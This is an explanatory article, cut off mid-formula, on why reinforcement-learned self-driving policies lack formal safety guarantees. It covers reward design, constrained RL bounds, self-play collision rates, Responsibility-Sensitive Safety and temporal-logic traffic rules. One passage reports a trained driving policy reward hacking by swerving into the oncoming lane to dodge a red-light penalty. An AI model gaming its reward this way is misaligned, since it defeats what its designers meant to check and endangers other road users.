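# Formal safety guarantees for learned driving policies in urban traffic

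## What a driving policy is and what a guarantee about it says

A driving policy is the rule that maps what a self-driving car's sensors pick up to steering, throttle and braking. Older systems relied on hand-written rules, but in many current systems the policy is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers that engineers set by training. The car that the policy drives is called the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it.

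Anyone who puts a car with a learned driving policy on a city street would like a guarantee, such as a proof that it will never hit a pedestrian. Researchers can prove statements of roughly this kind, but each proof holds only for certain situations and under certain assumptions, and the conclusion means little without them.

### The driving loop

A policy works in short steps. In *DriveZero* (2026), from Xiaomi's driving team, the policy is a network that runs five times a second. At each step, it receives the recent positions of up to 96 other road users, up to 256 pieces of the local map, the state of the traffic lights and two points to steer for. It returns two numbers, which set how quickly the car's acceleration and steering angle should change. The car and the other road users then move, and the network receives a new observation for the next step.

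Other policies are end-to-end models, single networks that take camera images and other sensor data directly. They run in the same loop, but many of them return a planned path for the next few seconds, which a separate controller then follows.

Engineers call this setting a closed loop because each action changes the next observation. If the policy steers slightly too far, the next image shows the road from a slightly wrong angle, and the policy has to act on that image. In open-loop evaluation, as *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it, the evaluator scores the policy's output against what an expert driver did next in a recording, and the output doesn't change what the policy sees next. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo compares replaying recorded traffic to walking into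 a video, because the other cars move but nothing the ego vehicle does affects them.

The theory also distinguishes the state from the observation. The state is the full situation, including, for example, a child hidden behind a parked van. The observation is the part of the state that reaches the network. Two states, such as the same street with and without the child, can produce the same observation, and a policy that uses only that observation will then act the same way in both.

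### Two ways to train a policy

Imitation learning starts from recorded driving. Each recorded moment pairs an observation o with a target y, which is what the driver did or the path the driver took. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write the training problem as minimizing the average of L(y, π(o)) over all pairs, where π is the policy and L measures how far its output is from y. The driver's actions are sometimes missing from the data. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, calculated the steering and acceleration that would have produced the recorded positions.

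The method is simple and scales with the amount of recorded driving. But good drivers seldom drift out of their lane, so the recordings hold few examples of how to get back. Yang and colleagues describe how a small deviation from the lane center can grow, step by step, until the car leaves the road. The averaged difference L also leaves out some things that matter. Two paths can be equally far from the human one even if one is smooth and the other is full of needless hard braking.

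Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a score. The policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a number called the reward rates each step. Lu and colleagues set this out in the standard form, a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how the state changes after an action, a reward for each step, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The goal is the policy with the highest expected value of

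r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the second, and so on. A γ just below 1 makes later rewards count slightly less.

An episode is one run from start to finish. In Xiaomi's training, an episode starts from a recorded traffic scene and lasts at most 110 steps, or 22 seconds, and a serious safety violation ends it early. The reward combines penalties for such violations, a bonus for reaching the goal and small amounts for safe, lawful and comfortable driving. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm makes actions more likely if they received more reward than expected and less likely if they received less. Xiaomi's simulator ran up to 196,608 scenes in parallel, and the algorithm updated the network 2,400 times in about 21 hours. If every scene contributed one full-length run to each update, the total would be about 330 years of driving. Much of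 the early driving would have been dangerous on real roads, which is why the training uses a simulator.

A simulator can also give the network exact positions that no real sensor provides. Xiaomi's team trained its first network on such data, then trained a second, camera-only network to copy the first one's paths. A proof about the first network would not carry over to the second, so a guarantee has to be about the network that runs in the car.

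Developers mostly combine the two kinds of training. Yang and colleagues describe a common sequence in which imitation comes first and reinforcement learning is one of several ways to refine the result. Lu and colleagues instead added the two objectives together, with a weight λ on the imitation term. Imitation then dominates where recordings are plentiful, and the reward dominates where they are sparse. Waymo's deployed system also uses both human driving data and reinforcement learning in a simulator, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*.

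### A left turn across traffic

In one example, two city streets cross without traffic signals in a country that drives on the right. The ego vehicle approaches from the south and must turn left into the western street. The turn is unprotected, meaning that no green arrow holds back the oncoming cars from the north, which have priority. A crosswalk spans the western street. A van stands at the left-hand curb just short of the corner and hides the near end of the crosswalk, so a person could be stepping off the sidewalk there without appearing in the car's sensor data.

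*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) sorts 21 driving behaviors by the setting in which they occur. It describes highways as having orderly lanes, high speeds and only vehicles, and city streets as having a mix of road users who negotiate who goes first. It ranks the unprotected left turn as the most demanding of the 21 for safety, because the driver must judge a gap in oncoming traffic, watch for people in the crosswalk and keep the car stable through the curve, all at once. The three researchers work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, and offer the list as an illustration. The ranking is their engineering judgment and is not based on crash counts.

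Left turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle account for 5.8 percent of all crashes, according to figures from the US road safety agency cited in *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (Shetty, Yu and colleagues, 2020).

The difficulty comes from crossing paths. On a highway, a car usually has to manage mainly its distance to the car ahead, and when both travel at about the same speed, there is time to correct a mistake. At the intersection, the paths of the ego vehicle and an oncoming car cross at close to a right angle. Safety depends on when each car occupies the shared patch of road, and a timing error of one second can cause a collision.

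Right of way determines who should go first. *Decision-making at Unsignalized Intersection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) uses a ranking that puts left turns below every other movement, so a car turning left must yield without directly knowing what the others intend. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) considers the reverse case, in which the self-driving car has priority and an oncoming driver wants to turn left across its path. According to the paper, drivers cut in often enough that the car must be ready to give way anyway. A proof that assumes everyone obeys the law therefore leaves out some of what happens on real streets.

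Pedestrians can stop, start or turn around within a step, and the van completely hides a region from the sensors. Shetty and colleagues, again citing the US agency, report that crashes at intersections are almost 335 times as likely as other crashes to have a turn with an obstructed view as their critical reason. Part of that ratio simply reflects that cars do most of their turning at intersections. Still, better sensors would not remove the problem, because the van would block even a perfect camera's view.

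### The operational design domain

No developer promises safe driving everywhere. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to drive, including the roads, speeds, weather and times of day. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from SAE J3016, which supplies most of the field's terms. A domain that includes the left turn might be mapped city streets with speed limits up to 30 miles per hour, by day, without snow.

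A developer who sets the boundaries of a vehicle's operational design domain must show that the vehicle drives safely inside it, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a person, according to the University of York's safety guidance *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*. If the developer cannot show enough, the guidance suggests narrowing the domain further. Regulators have taken up the idea too. In June 2026, a United Nations standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The March draft emphasized defining the operational design domain, as the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes.

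However, the domain describes places and conditions, and Shinde and colleagues stress that it does not specify what the car must be able to do there. "City streets by day" includes the intersection with the van, but it does not specify how long a gap the car needs before turning or how slowly it must pass the van.

### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee consists of a property, a set of situations, a list of assumptions and a time horizon. A typical guarantee is that for every starting state s₀ in a set S₀, every behavior w in a set W of possible behaviors of the other road users, and every time t from 0 to T, the state at time t lies outside a set U of unsafe states, such as those in which the ego vehicle touches someone. The property is staying out of U, S₀ is the set of situations covered, and T is the horizon. One assumption is that the other road users' behavior is in W. Other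 assumptions don't appear in the formula, for example that the brakes work and that the measured positions are right to within a few centimeters.

Shetty and colleagues worked through a case close to the left turn. Their intersection has signals but no left-turn arrow, and a queue of oncoming cars, themselves waiting to turn left, hides the through traffic in the next lane. The property is that a hidden through car can stop before it reaches the patch of road where the paths cross. The situations include the worst one, a through car just outside the ego vehicle's view at the moment the turn begins. From the geometry, the other driver first sees the turning car from 12 meters away. The driver takes a reaction time ρ to respond and then brakes at a rate a, so a car moving at speed v stops in time if

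v² ≤ 2a(12 − vρ).

With braking at 4 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, the fastest that Shetty and colleagues consider, the condition holds only up to about 17 miles per hour. With a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the slowest they consider, that maximum drops to about 9 miles per hour. Real traffic with right of way goes faster than either, so they conclude that no guarantee is available for this turn. The example also shows how much a guarantee can depend on an assumption, since changing only the assumed human reaction time nearly halves the permitted speed.

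The property needs the same scrutiny. "No collision" alone is useless because a car can satisfy it by never leaving the garage, as Shetty and colleagues remark. One can also require that the car eventually completes the turn, or at least check separately how often it does.

The horizon is the easiest part to overlook. Even if the ego vehicle is proven to touch nothing for the next two seconds, it could end up stopped across the oncoming lane with a truck fifteen meters away. The proof is useful only if the car can still reach a safe state afterwards. For the left turn, the natural horizon runs at least until the car has cleared the crosswalk.

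### Four kinds of claim

People use the word "safe" for claims of very different strength. Only proofs, whether worst-case or probabilistic, count as guarantees, while statistical estimates and test results are evidence.

A worst-case proof covers every situation its assumptions allow, however improbable. For the left turn, it could show that if no oncoming car exceeds 40 miles per hour and no pedestrian moves faster than a stated speed, the ego vehicle will not touch any of them before it has cleared the crosswalk. Such a proof does not require an estimate of how often people run into the road, but it tends to require very cautious driving, because the vehicle must be able to avoid a pedestrian who runs out from behind any van.

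A proof can also hold with a stated probability. For the left turn, the claim would be that if cars and pedestrians arrive at random at the stated rates, the chance of a collision during the turn is at most one in a million. Shetty and colleagues turn to this kind of claim once the worst-case guarantee has failed. They assume that through cars, now traveling at 25 miles per hour, arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that about one dangerous encounter in 1,490 ends in a crash, since drivers usually swerve or avoid the collision in some other way. On their figures, a car is dangerous if it arrives within a window of roughly one second. To keep the risk at one collision in a million turns, the chance of an arrival in that window must stay below about 0.15 percent, or about one through car every eleven minutes, which is the traffic of a quiet street. The claim also depends on the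 arrival rate and the factor of 1,490, both of which someone has to measure.

A statistical estimate comes from counting what happened. If a fleet has made the left turn three million times without a collision, then with 95 percent confidence its collision rate is below one in a million turns, provided that the turns were independent and conditions stayed the same. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles provide data for estimates of this kind. Such an estimate needs no model of pedestrians because the fleet drove among real ones, but it applies only to the streets and software of the period in which the fleet drove.

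A test result is narrower still. For the left turn, it might be that the policy completed 995 of 1,000 simulated turns without a collision. How well that result applies to other turns depends on how the testers chose the thousand, and similar turns can have different outcomes. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ran driving models through simulated turns from several slightly different starts, some shifted sideways by half a meter or rotated by three degrees, and found that the same model can pass a turn from one start and fail it from another. A worst-case proof for that turn would have to cover both starts and every position in between.

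## Why reinforcement learning does not produce a guarantee

Reinforcement learning usually makes a driving policy safer, and a policy trained over a billion simulated kilometers may crash very rarely, but this training does not guarantee safety. The training algorithm raises an average score estimated from a finite number of simulated trips, and a policy with a high average score can still crash in a particular situation, such as a left turn past a van.

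### Training maximizes an average

Suppose a trip scores 50 points if the car reaches its goal, −10 if it runs out of time and −50 if it collides. A bold policy reaches the goal on 95 percent of trips and collides on 5 percent, so its average score is 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 50 = 45. A cautious policy never collides, but it reaches the goal on only 60 percent of trips and times out on the rest, so its average is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 10 = 26. Training to maximize the average score therefore selects the bold policy, and would still do so at any collision rate below 24 percent.

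The obvious remedy is a larger penalty. If a collision costs C points and the bold policy collides at rate p, the two policies tie when

p = 24 / (50 + C).

With a penalty of 5,000 points, the break-even collision rate is still about 0.5 percent, or one trip in 210. Lowering it to one trip in a million would require a penalty of about 24 million points, and no finite penalty brings it to zero. Huge penalties also make learning erratic, because most batches of trips would contain no collision and so no penalty, while a single collision would outweigh everything else in its batch.

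In practice, the penalty for a collision can be modest. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) gives simulated drivers one point for each waypoint they reach. Even the most careful drivers lose four points for a collision at 10 meters per second, which cancels the reward for four waypoints.

Training still rewards safety. A policy that reached the goal on 95 percent of trips and timed out on the other 5 percent would score 47, more than the bold policy. Training therefore tends to remove the collisions that can be avoided with little delay. The remaining collisions take longer to avoid, as they usually do at an unprotected left turn, where the driver has to wait for a longer gap.

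A reward also covers only what its designers put into it. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line spans only the lane that enters the intersection, and the policy sometimes swung into the oncoming lane to get around it, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. These detours accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. The reward did not cover yielding to pedestrians, and in 15 percent of the test scenes with a pedestrian walking over a crosswalk, the policy drove across in front of the person.

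### Limiting the expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning takes safety out of the reward and makes it a separate condition. Its standard model, the constrained Markov decision process, adds a cost c for each step and a limit d. The task is then to

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected reward from before and E stands for the average over all trips that the policy π might produce.

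Let the cost be 1 at the step where the car collides, which ends the trip, and 0 at every other step. Without discounting, J_C(π) is the probability of a collision per trip, and a limit of 0.01 allows a crash on one trip in a hundred. The limit doesn't restrict where the crashes happen. If 1 percent of trips include the left turn past the van, a policy that crashes there every time and nowhere else meets the condition. Discounting loosens the limit further. With γ = 0.99, a collision at the hundredth step counts as 0.37 of a collision, so a policy whose crashes all come that late can crash on 2.7 percent of its trips and still meet the limit.

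Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, object to adding up costs at all, because a low total does not ensure that every state is safe. They instead require the whole trip, up to a chosen horizon, to stay safe with at least a stated probability. For example, if the cost is the number of seconds a car spends within a meter of a pedestrian, an average of half a second per trip could mean half a second on every trip, or fifty seconds on one trip in a hundred and none on the rest.

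Setting the limit on expected cost to zero would not guarantee the absence of collisions, because the available algorithms meet their limits only approximately. If the expected cost were exactly zero, collisions would have probability zero, at least in the simulator, since costs are never negative.

Lagrangian methods include the cost limit d in the score by maximizing J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d). They raise the weight λ while the measured cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below, so λ is in effect a collision penalty that the algorithm tunes itself. Tangri and Calliess point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) that these methods do not bound how far the policy can exceed the limit during training.

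Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, do provide a bound. Their algorithm allows each update to change the policy's action probabilities only a little, by at most δ on a standard measure of difference averaged over the states visited. Within this trust region, it uses trips driven by the old policy to predict the cost of each candidate, and picks the candidate with the best predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the limit. They prove that the true expected cost of the new policy is then at most

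d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from following the new policy instead of the old one for a single step.

The second term can be too large for the bound to be useful. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, it comes to 14. Under the cost above, a trip can contain only one collision, so its cost never exceeds 1 and a bound of 14 rules out nothing. Reducing the term to 0.01 with the same ε would require a δ of about five billionths, and the policy would then hardly change from one update to the next.

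The theorem also assumes that the old policy's expected costs are known. A real training run estimates them from sampled trips, and Tangri and Calliess note that the bound does not account for the resulting estimation error. Achiam and colleagues derive a stricter update rule that would keep a policy within its limits after every update if it started within them, but its steps would be too small to be useful. The algorithm used in practice is an approximation, so they promise only "near-constraint satisfaction".

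A method with a stronger theoretical guarantee doesn't necessarily perform better in experiments. According to *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a Lagrangian version of a popular training algorithm keeps to its constraints better than Constrained Policy Optimization, which has the stronger guarantee. Both kinds of method start from the same limit on expected cost, as *CSPO* (2026) sets out, so they limit only the average cost over many drives, not the cost of each drive.

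Tangri and Calliess try to limit the probability of a high cost directly. For a total cost with mean μ and variance σ², Cantelli's inequality states that the chance of reaching a limit ℓ above the mean is at most

σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²),

whatever the shape of the distribution. Their algorithm keeps this quantity below a chosen threshold. It works well when costs build up over many steps, as closeness to other cars does. For collisions alone it offers little, because a batch of trips without a collision gives an estimated mean and variance of zero, and the bound then comes out as zero whatever the true collision rate. Even in the favorable case, Tangri and Calliess state that no update of theirs guarantees that the new policy meets the limit.

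### Rare events in the training data

Suppose some dangerous event, such as a child running out from behind a parked van, happens on one trip in a million. The chance that n independent trips include it at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which reaches 95 percent at about three million trips. A sample of 100,000 trips would miss it about nine times out of ten, so a policy that crashes whenever the event occurs would usually look the same in that sample as one that never crashes.

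Large simulators can run far more than three million trips. If every scene in Xiaomi's training contributed one trip to each update, the total was about 472 million, and a one-in-a-million event would have occurred about 470 times. But the trips were spread over 2,400 updates, and about 82 percent of those updates would not have included the event. Between occurrences, the algorithm keeps changing the same network on ordinary traffic, which may undo what the network learned from the event. The calculation also assumes that the simulator produces the event at its real frequency. More trips won't help if no simulated child ever runs out from behind a van.

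Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that orderly driving between intersections came to dominate their data as the policy improved. Their algorithm therefore discards the roughly 80 percent of steps whose outcomes were close to the network's predictions and learns from the rest. This more than doubled training speed and led to more robust policies. The method makes better use of unusual situations already in the data, but it can't add new ones.

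### Inputs close to the training data

Training adjusts the network's output on the observations that come up in training. On all other observations, the output follows from the weights, and ordinary training sets no limit on how fast it can change between two similar inputs. If each of ten layers can double the difference between two inputs, the whole network can magnify it about a thousandfold. Many policies also pick from a short list of actions. The policy that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained has twelve, ranging from a sharp increase in braking to a gentle increase in acceleration. When two actions have almost the same score, moving an oncoming car by a few centimeters can change which one the policy picks.

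The car's own response matters as much as the traffic. In the Tartu project, policies trained on cars with uniform steering and throttle response made no meaningful progress in CARLA, another driving simulator, because they steered too much or too little. They started to cope once Sisask and colleagues randomly varied the steering and acceleration response by up to 10 percent during training. This variation exposes a policy to a wider range of conditions, but it doesn't guarantee how the policy will behave in conditions that fall between the ones it trained on.

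A developer also cannot simply train on the failures until they are gone, because the same weights determine the policy's behavior in every scene. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, tested an existing policy in 1,708 simulated scenes from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded city driving. It collided or left the road in 244 of them. They then retrained it by reinforcement learning on scenes in which it drove unsafely. The new policy handled 45.5 percent of the 244 safely, but it failed in 593 of the 1,464 scenes that had gone well before, so total failures roughly tripled. Mixing ordinary scenes into the retraining would probably have caused fewer new failures, but a developer who changes the weights still has to check the whole policy again.

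### Hidden parts of the scene

A policy acts only on its observation, so training can at best find the action with the highest average score over all the scenes that produce the same observation. Suppose that on one left turn in a thousand a child is hidden behind the van, and that a car turning at normal speed hits the child. With the scores above, normal speed averages 0.999 × 50 − 0.001 × 50 = 49.9. Suppose also that creeping past the van is always safe but makes the car run out of time on one trip in a hundred, which lowers its average to 49.4. Training therefore produces a policy that turns at normal speed, which cannot meet a worst-case guarantee because the guarantee would have to cover the turn with the child.

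This choice doesn't arise in many simulators. If the simulator gives the policy the position of a child hidden behind a van, the policy gains nothing by slowing down for vans in general. Sisask and colleagues trained with perfect observation and call this a more fundamental limitation than their collision rates. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues add some noise and show each car only its 20 nearest neighbors, but they don't model objects that block the view. Simulating blocked views would teach a policy more caution, though how much would again depend on how often a hidden child appears and how heavily a collision is penalized.

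### Exploration

A reinforcement learning algorithm normally has to try an action, or something like it, to learn that the action is bad. The driving agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) begin with random behavior and crash frequently. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tracked how their policy learned to merge several lanes into one around an accident. After 100 million steps of experience, the simulated cars still left their lanes and crashed. They merged reliably only after 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometers of driving.

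A constraint on expected cost would not prevent these early failures, because the algorithm first has to find out which actions incur that cost. Training therefore has to stay almost entirely in simulation, and what the policy learns depends on how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

### The case for self-play

The best argument that the lack of a guarantee matters less than it seems comes from self-play, training in which the other road users run the same policy as the ego vehicle. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple built a simulator called Gigaflow that runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One network of three million weights controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, and a second network of the same size estimates future rewards during training. In under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, the simulator generated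 1.6 billion kilometers of experience, or about 9,500 years of driving, without any recordings of human drivers.

The design addresses several of the problems above. Each simulated driver receives its own random reward weights, so some drive carefully, others run red lights and a few drive against traffic. No driver can observe another's weights or destination. Up to 5 percent of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent brake hard for no reason. Traffic lights change at random intervals or are missing. A policy can't do well in this traffic by relying on other drivers to behave sensibly.

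After training, the policy drove an average of more than 3 million kilometers, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). For comparison, the Apple team cites a US average for human drivers of one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometers, and one crash per 24,800 kilometers in San Francisco.

The test was much gentler than training. All 50 cars in each world ran the trained policy, set to its safest style. The team removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, used regular traffic lights, let the policy decide more often and made each car appear 10 centimeters larger on every side. The human figures come from real streets with all kinds of traffic, and the US average leaves out crashes not reported to the police. The 3 million kilometers are therefore a statistical estimate of how often careful copies of one policy crash when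 driving among themselves in a simulator. The result is impressive and shows that a network can make very long runs of good decisions, but it is an average rate above zero and covers no stated set of situations. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that claims about the physical world must wait for methods of transferring the policy to it, and that they largely left out perception.

The team also tested the policy among cars it did not control, in 44,097 eight-second scenes based on Waymo's recordings. The other cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. The policy had 187 collisions. The team reviewed each one and judged that the policy could have avoided five. They attributed the rest to scenes that began with a collision or to the actions of other cars, such as swerving into the policy's car. The scenes add up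 to about 98 hours, so even by this count there was one avoidable collision every 20 hours, compared with one incident of any kind in 17.5 years when the policy drove among copies of itself. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the recordings contain an unusual amount of interaction and some of the five collisions also involved faulty data or erratic cars. Still, the gap is so large that no one should quote the 17.5-year figure without saying what traffic it was measured in. The excused collisions also matter for a guarantee, which would have to assume that other cars never swerve into the policy's car.

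### Collision rates in other traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the traffic makes such a difference. The team trained policies by self-play for 100 billion steps with fixed reward weights. With a simple reward, the policy was at fault in almost no collisions when the surrounding cars ran the same policy. Among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, its collision rate was about ten times as high, and further training did not steadily reduce it. They credit Gigaflow's random reward weights with narrowing this gap. However, *SHRED* (2026) points out that all of Gigaflow's road users share one model of motion and one way of choosing destinations, which limits how varied its traffic can be.

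Policies that train together can also settle on their own conventions. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car behind a yield line on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. Both cars ran the same policy and never collided, but in 59 percent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the yield lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. Two copies of the policy can coordinate this way, but a human driver on the main road expects to go first. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, describe such conventions as effective but incompatible with people, and add 30 minutes of human driving to the training to counter them.

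Sisask and colleagues tested their two policies on the same kind of Waymo scenes as the Apple team. The collision rates were 2.2 and 4.3 percent, compared with 0.43 percent for Gigaflow. Each of their networks was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's two combined, and they trained on 57 and 630 years of driving instead of 9,500, so more computing might close much of the gap. Sisask and colleagues also traced a fifth of the failures they examined to vehicles that appeared right in front of the car or inside it, but they conclude that the collision rates are still too high for real traffic.

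Guan and Li went beyond retraining and built a method with a safety theorem. It leaves the original policy unchanged in states where that policy would stay safe forever, and corrects its output only in states from which the car can still return to those safe states. The theorem assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, and that the algorithm knows exactly which states are safe and which are recoverable. In the working system, neural networks estimate which states are safe and which are recoverable. The corrected policy did far better than the retrained one. It failed in only 13 of the 1,464 scenes that had been safe, but still failed in 127 of the 244 that had been unsafe.

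## Writing down what safe driving means

Guan and Li's theorem assumes that the algorithm has the exact set of safe states, so someone has to define that set first. Engineers call this definition a specification, and it must be precise enough for a computer to check. Krasowski (2024) notes in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles* that people intuitively understand the obvious candidate, "never collide", but that formalizing it is often tedious. If the specification is too loose, standing still may be the only action that a program can verify as safe at a city intersection.

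### Why no proof can rule out every collision

No car can be certain of avoiding every accident among human drivers. Another driver can run into it even when it is standing still. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) shows this with the example of a car on a highway with others on all sides, which can do nothing if one of them swerves into it.

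The difficulty is choosing W, the set of behaviors that a guarantee allows other road users. If W includes everything they could physically do, no policy can be guaranteed to avoid collisions. Researchers therefore restrict W with stated limits, for example on how hard others brake, and require only that the ego vehicle never cause a collision while others stay within those limits. A collision doesn't violate the guarantee if another road user exceeded a limit or is responsible for the collision under the guarantee's definitions.

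### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known specification of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and two co-authors developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. It formalizes the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It starts from five rules. Drivers must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on their right of way when someone fails to yield. They must take care where their view is limited and avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

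RSS turns these rules into distances. For each pair of cars, it defines a minimum safe distance along the lane and another across it. A situation is dangerous only when the cars are closer than both minimums. For instance, two cars side by side in neighboring lanes are in no danger until they drift toward each other.

When a situation becomes dangerous, the ego vehicle must make the "proper response". If it is too close to the car ahead, it may still accelerate during a response time ρ, at a rate of at most a. It must then brake at a rate of at least b_min until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If the two cars are too close sideways, they must stop moving toward each other.

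For two cars traveling in the same direction, the minimum following distance is

d = v_r ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, v_f is the speed of the front car, and b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car assumes of the front car. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers during its response time, in the worst case while still accelerating. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

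Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The distance is then 6.9 + 0.4 + 29.6 − 12.1, or about 25 meters. If the ego vehicle can count on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the third term drops to 19.7 and the distance to about 15 meters.

That parameter has a large effect on how much traffic a lane can carry. If every car is 5 meters long and keeps exactly the minimum distance, a lane carries about 1,700 cars an hour with the longer gap and 2,500 with the shorter one. But if a car keeps the shorter gap of 15 meters and can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, in the worst case it hits the stopped car ahead at about 32 km/h.

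The proof that the rear car never hits the front car is an induction over time. If the distance is safe now, it must become unsafe before any collision. At the moment it does, it is still just long enough for the rear car to respond and stop, even if the front car brakes at b_max. The rear car therefore either regains a safe distance or stops without a collision, and the same argument then applies again. The guarantee holds indefinitely, provided that the assumed limits continue to hold.

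The method extends to many cars because the ego vehicle can calculate the highest acceleration allowed with respect to each car and follow the lowest of these limits. This works because the proper response never requires a car to speed up. If the ego vehicle also had to accelerate away from a car approaching from behind, that requirement could conflict with braking for the car in front.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that move continuously, to give a computer-checked proof of the rules for driving along a lane.

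Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a case that the distance formula misses. The formula assumes that the gap is shortest once both cars have stopped, which may be false if the rear car has better brakes. If both cars are traveling at 50 km/h and the front car brakes at 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², the formula gives a distance of zero, but the rear car closes in by about 2.4 meters before its better brakes take effect. The paper corrects the formula to cover such cases.

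### Right of way and hidden road users

At an intersection, RSS treats each car as following a route and gives some routes priority. The ego vehicle approaching the left turn is safe with respect to an oncoming car as long as it can still respond and stop before the oncoming lane. With the first set of numbers above, responding and stopping takes about 9 meters at 20 km/h.

It may also turn ahead of an oncoming car that has enough room to brake. At 50 km/h, the oncoming car needs about 37 meters if its driver responds in half a second, or about 83 meters if the driver takes two seconds, under the same assumption about acceleration. Finally, it may turn if the two cars cannot reach the shared patch of road at the same time.

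A car with priority must still avoid a collision if it can. For example, a driver with a green light must brake for a car stuck in the intersection if there is room to do so. The same applies to pedestrians, although the numbers differ. For someone standing on a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and an acceleration of 2 m/s², so the car must be able to stop at least half a meter from that person. A car may pass at normal speed when a pedestrian is waiting at a red light. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car is not responsible.

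If the ego vehicle had to allow for a car approaching at any speed from behind every building, it could never pull out. RSS therefore lets it assume that hidden road users keep to reasonable speeds, which depend on the place and on who has priority. It may also assume that they are not already in a situation that only improper driving could have led to, but it must plan for every other possibility.

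Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow the assumption that a pedestrian hidden by a parked vehicle will not jump out in front of the car. Under that assumption, the car could drive at normal speed past the van at the corner, hit a child who runs out, and still satisfy the specification. If a developer instead assumed that someone may emerge at the crosswalk at 2 or 3 meters per second, the car would have to creep past the van. The proof holds under either assumption, so someone has to decide which is acceptable.

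### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff write in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that RSS has no legal basis because it does not derive from any country's traffic law. They instead translate the German traffic code into temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens and when.

Its main operators have everyday names. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives the examples "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left". "Until" describes sequences: "p until q" means that q happens at some point and p holds at every step before it. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, use it to describe passing on the right, which German law generally forbids on motorways:

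behind until (right until in front).

The ego vehicle passes on the right if it is behind the other car until it is to that car's right, and then stays on the right until it is in front. Each rule has the form "always (premise implies conclusion)", with the exceptions in the premise. For the rule on passing on the right, the exceptions include dense traffic and acceleration lanes.

Maierhofer and his co-authors translate the rule for left turns. In words, a car turning left without priority over an oncoming car may enter the intersection only if it does not endanger that car. With e for the ego vehicle and o for the oncoming one, the formula is roughly

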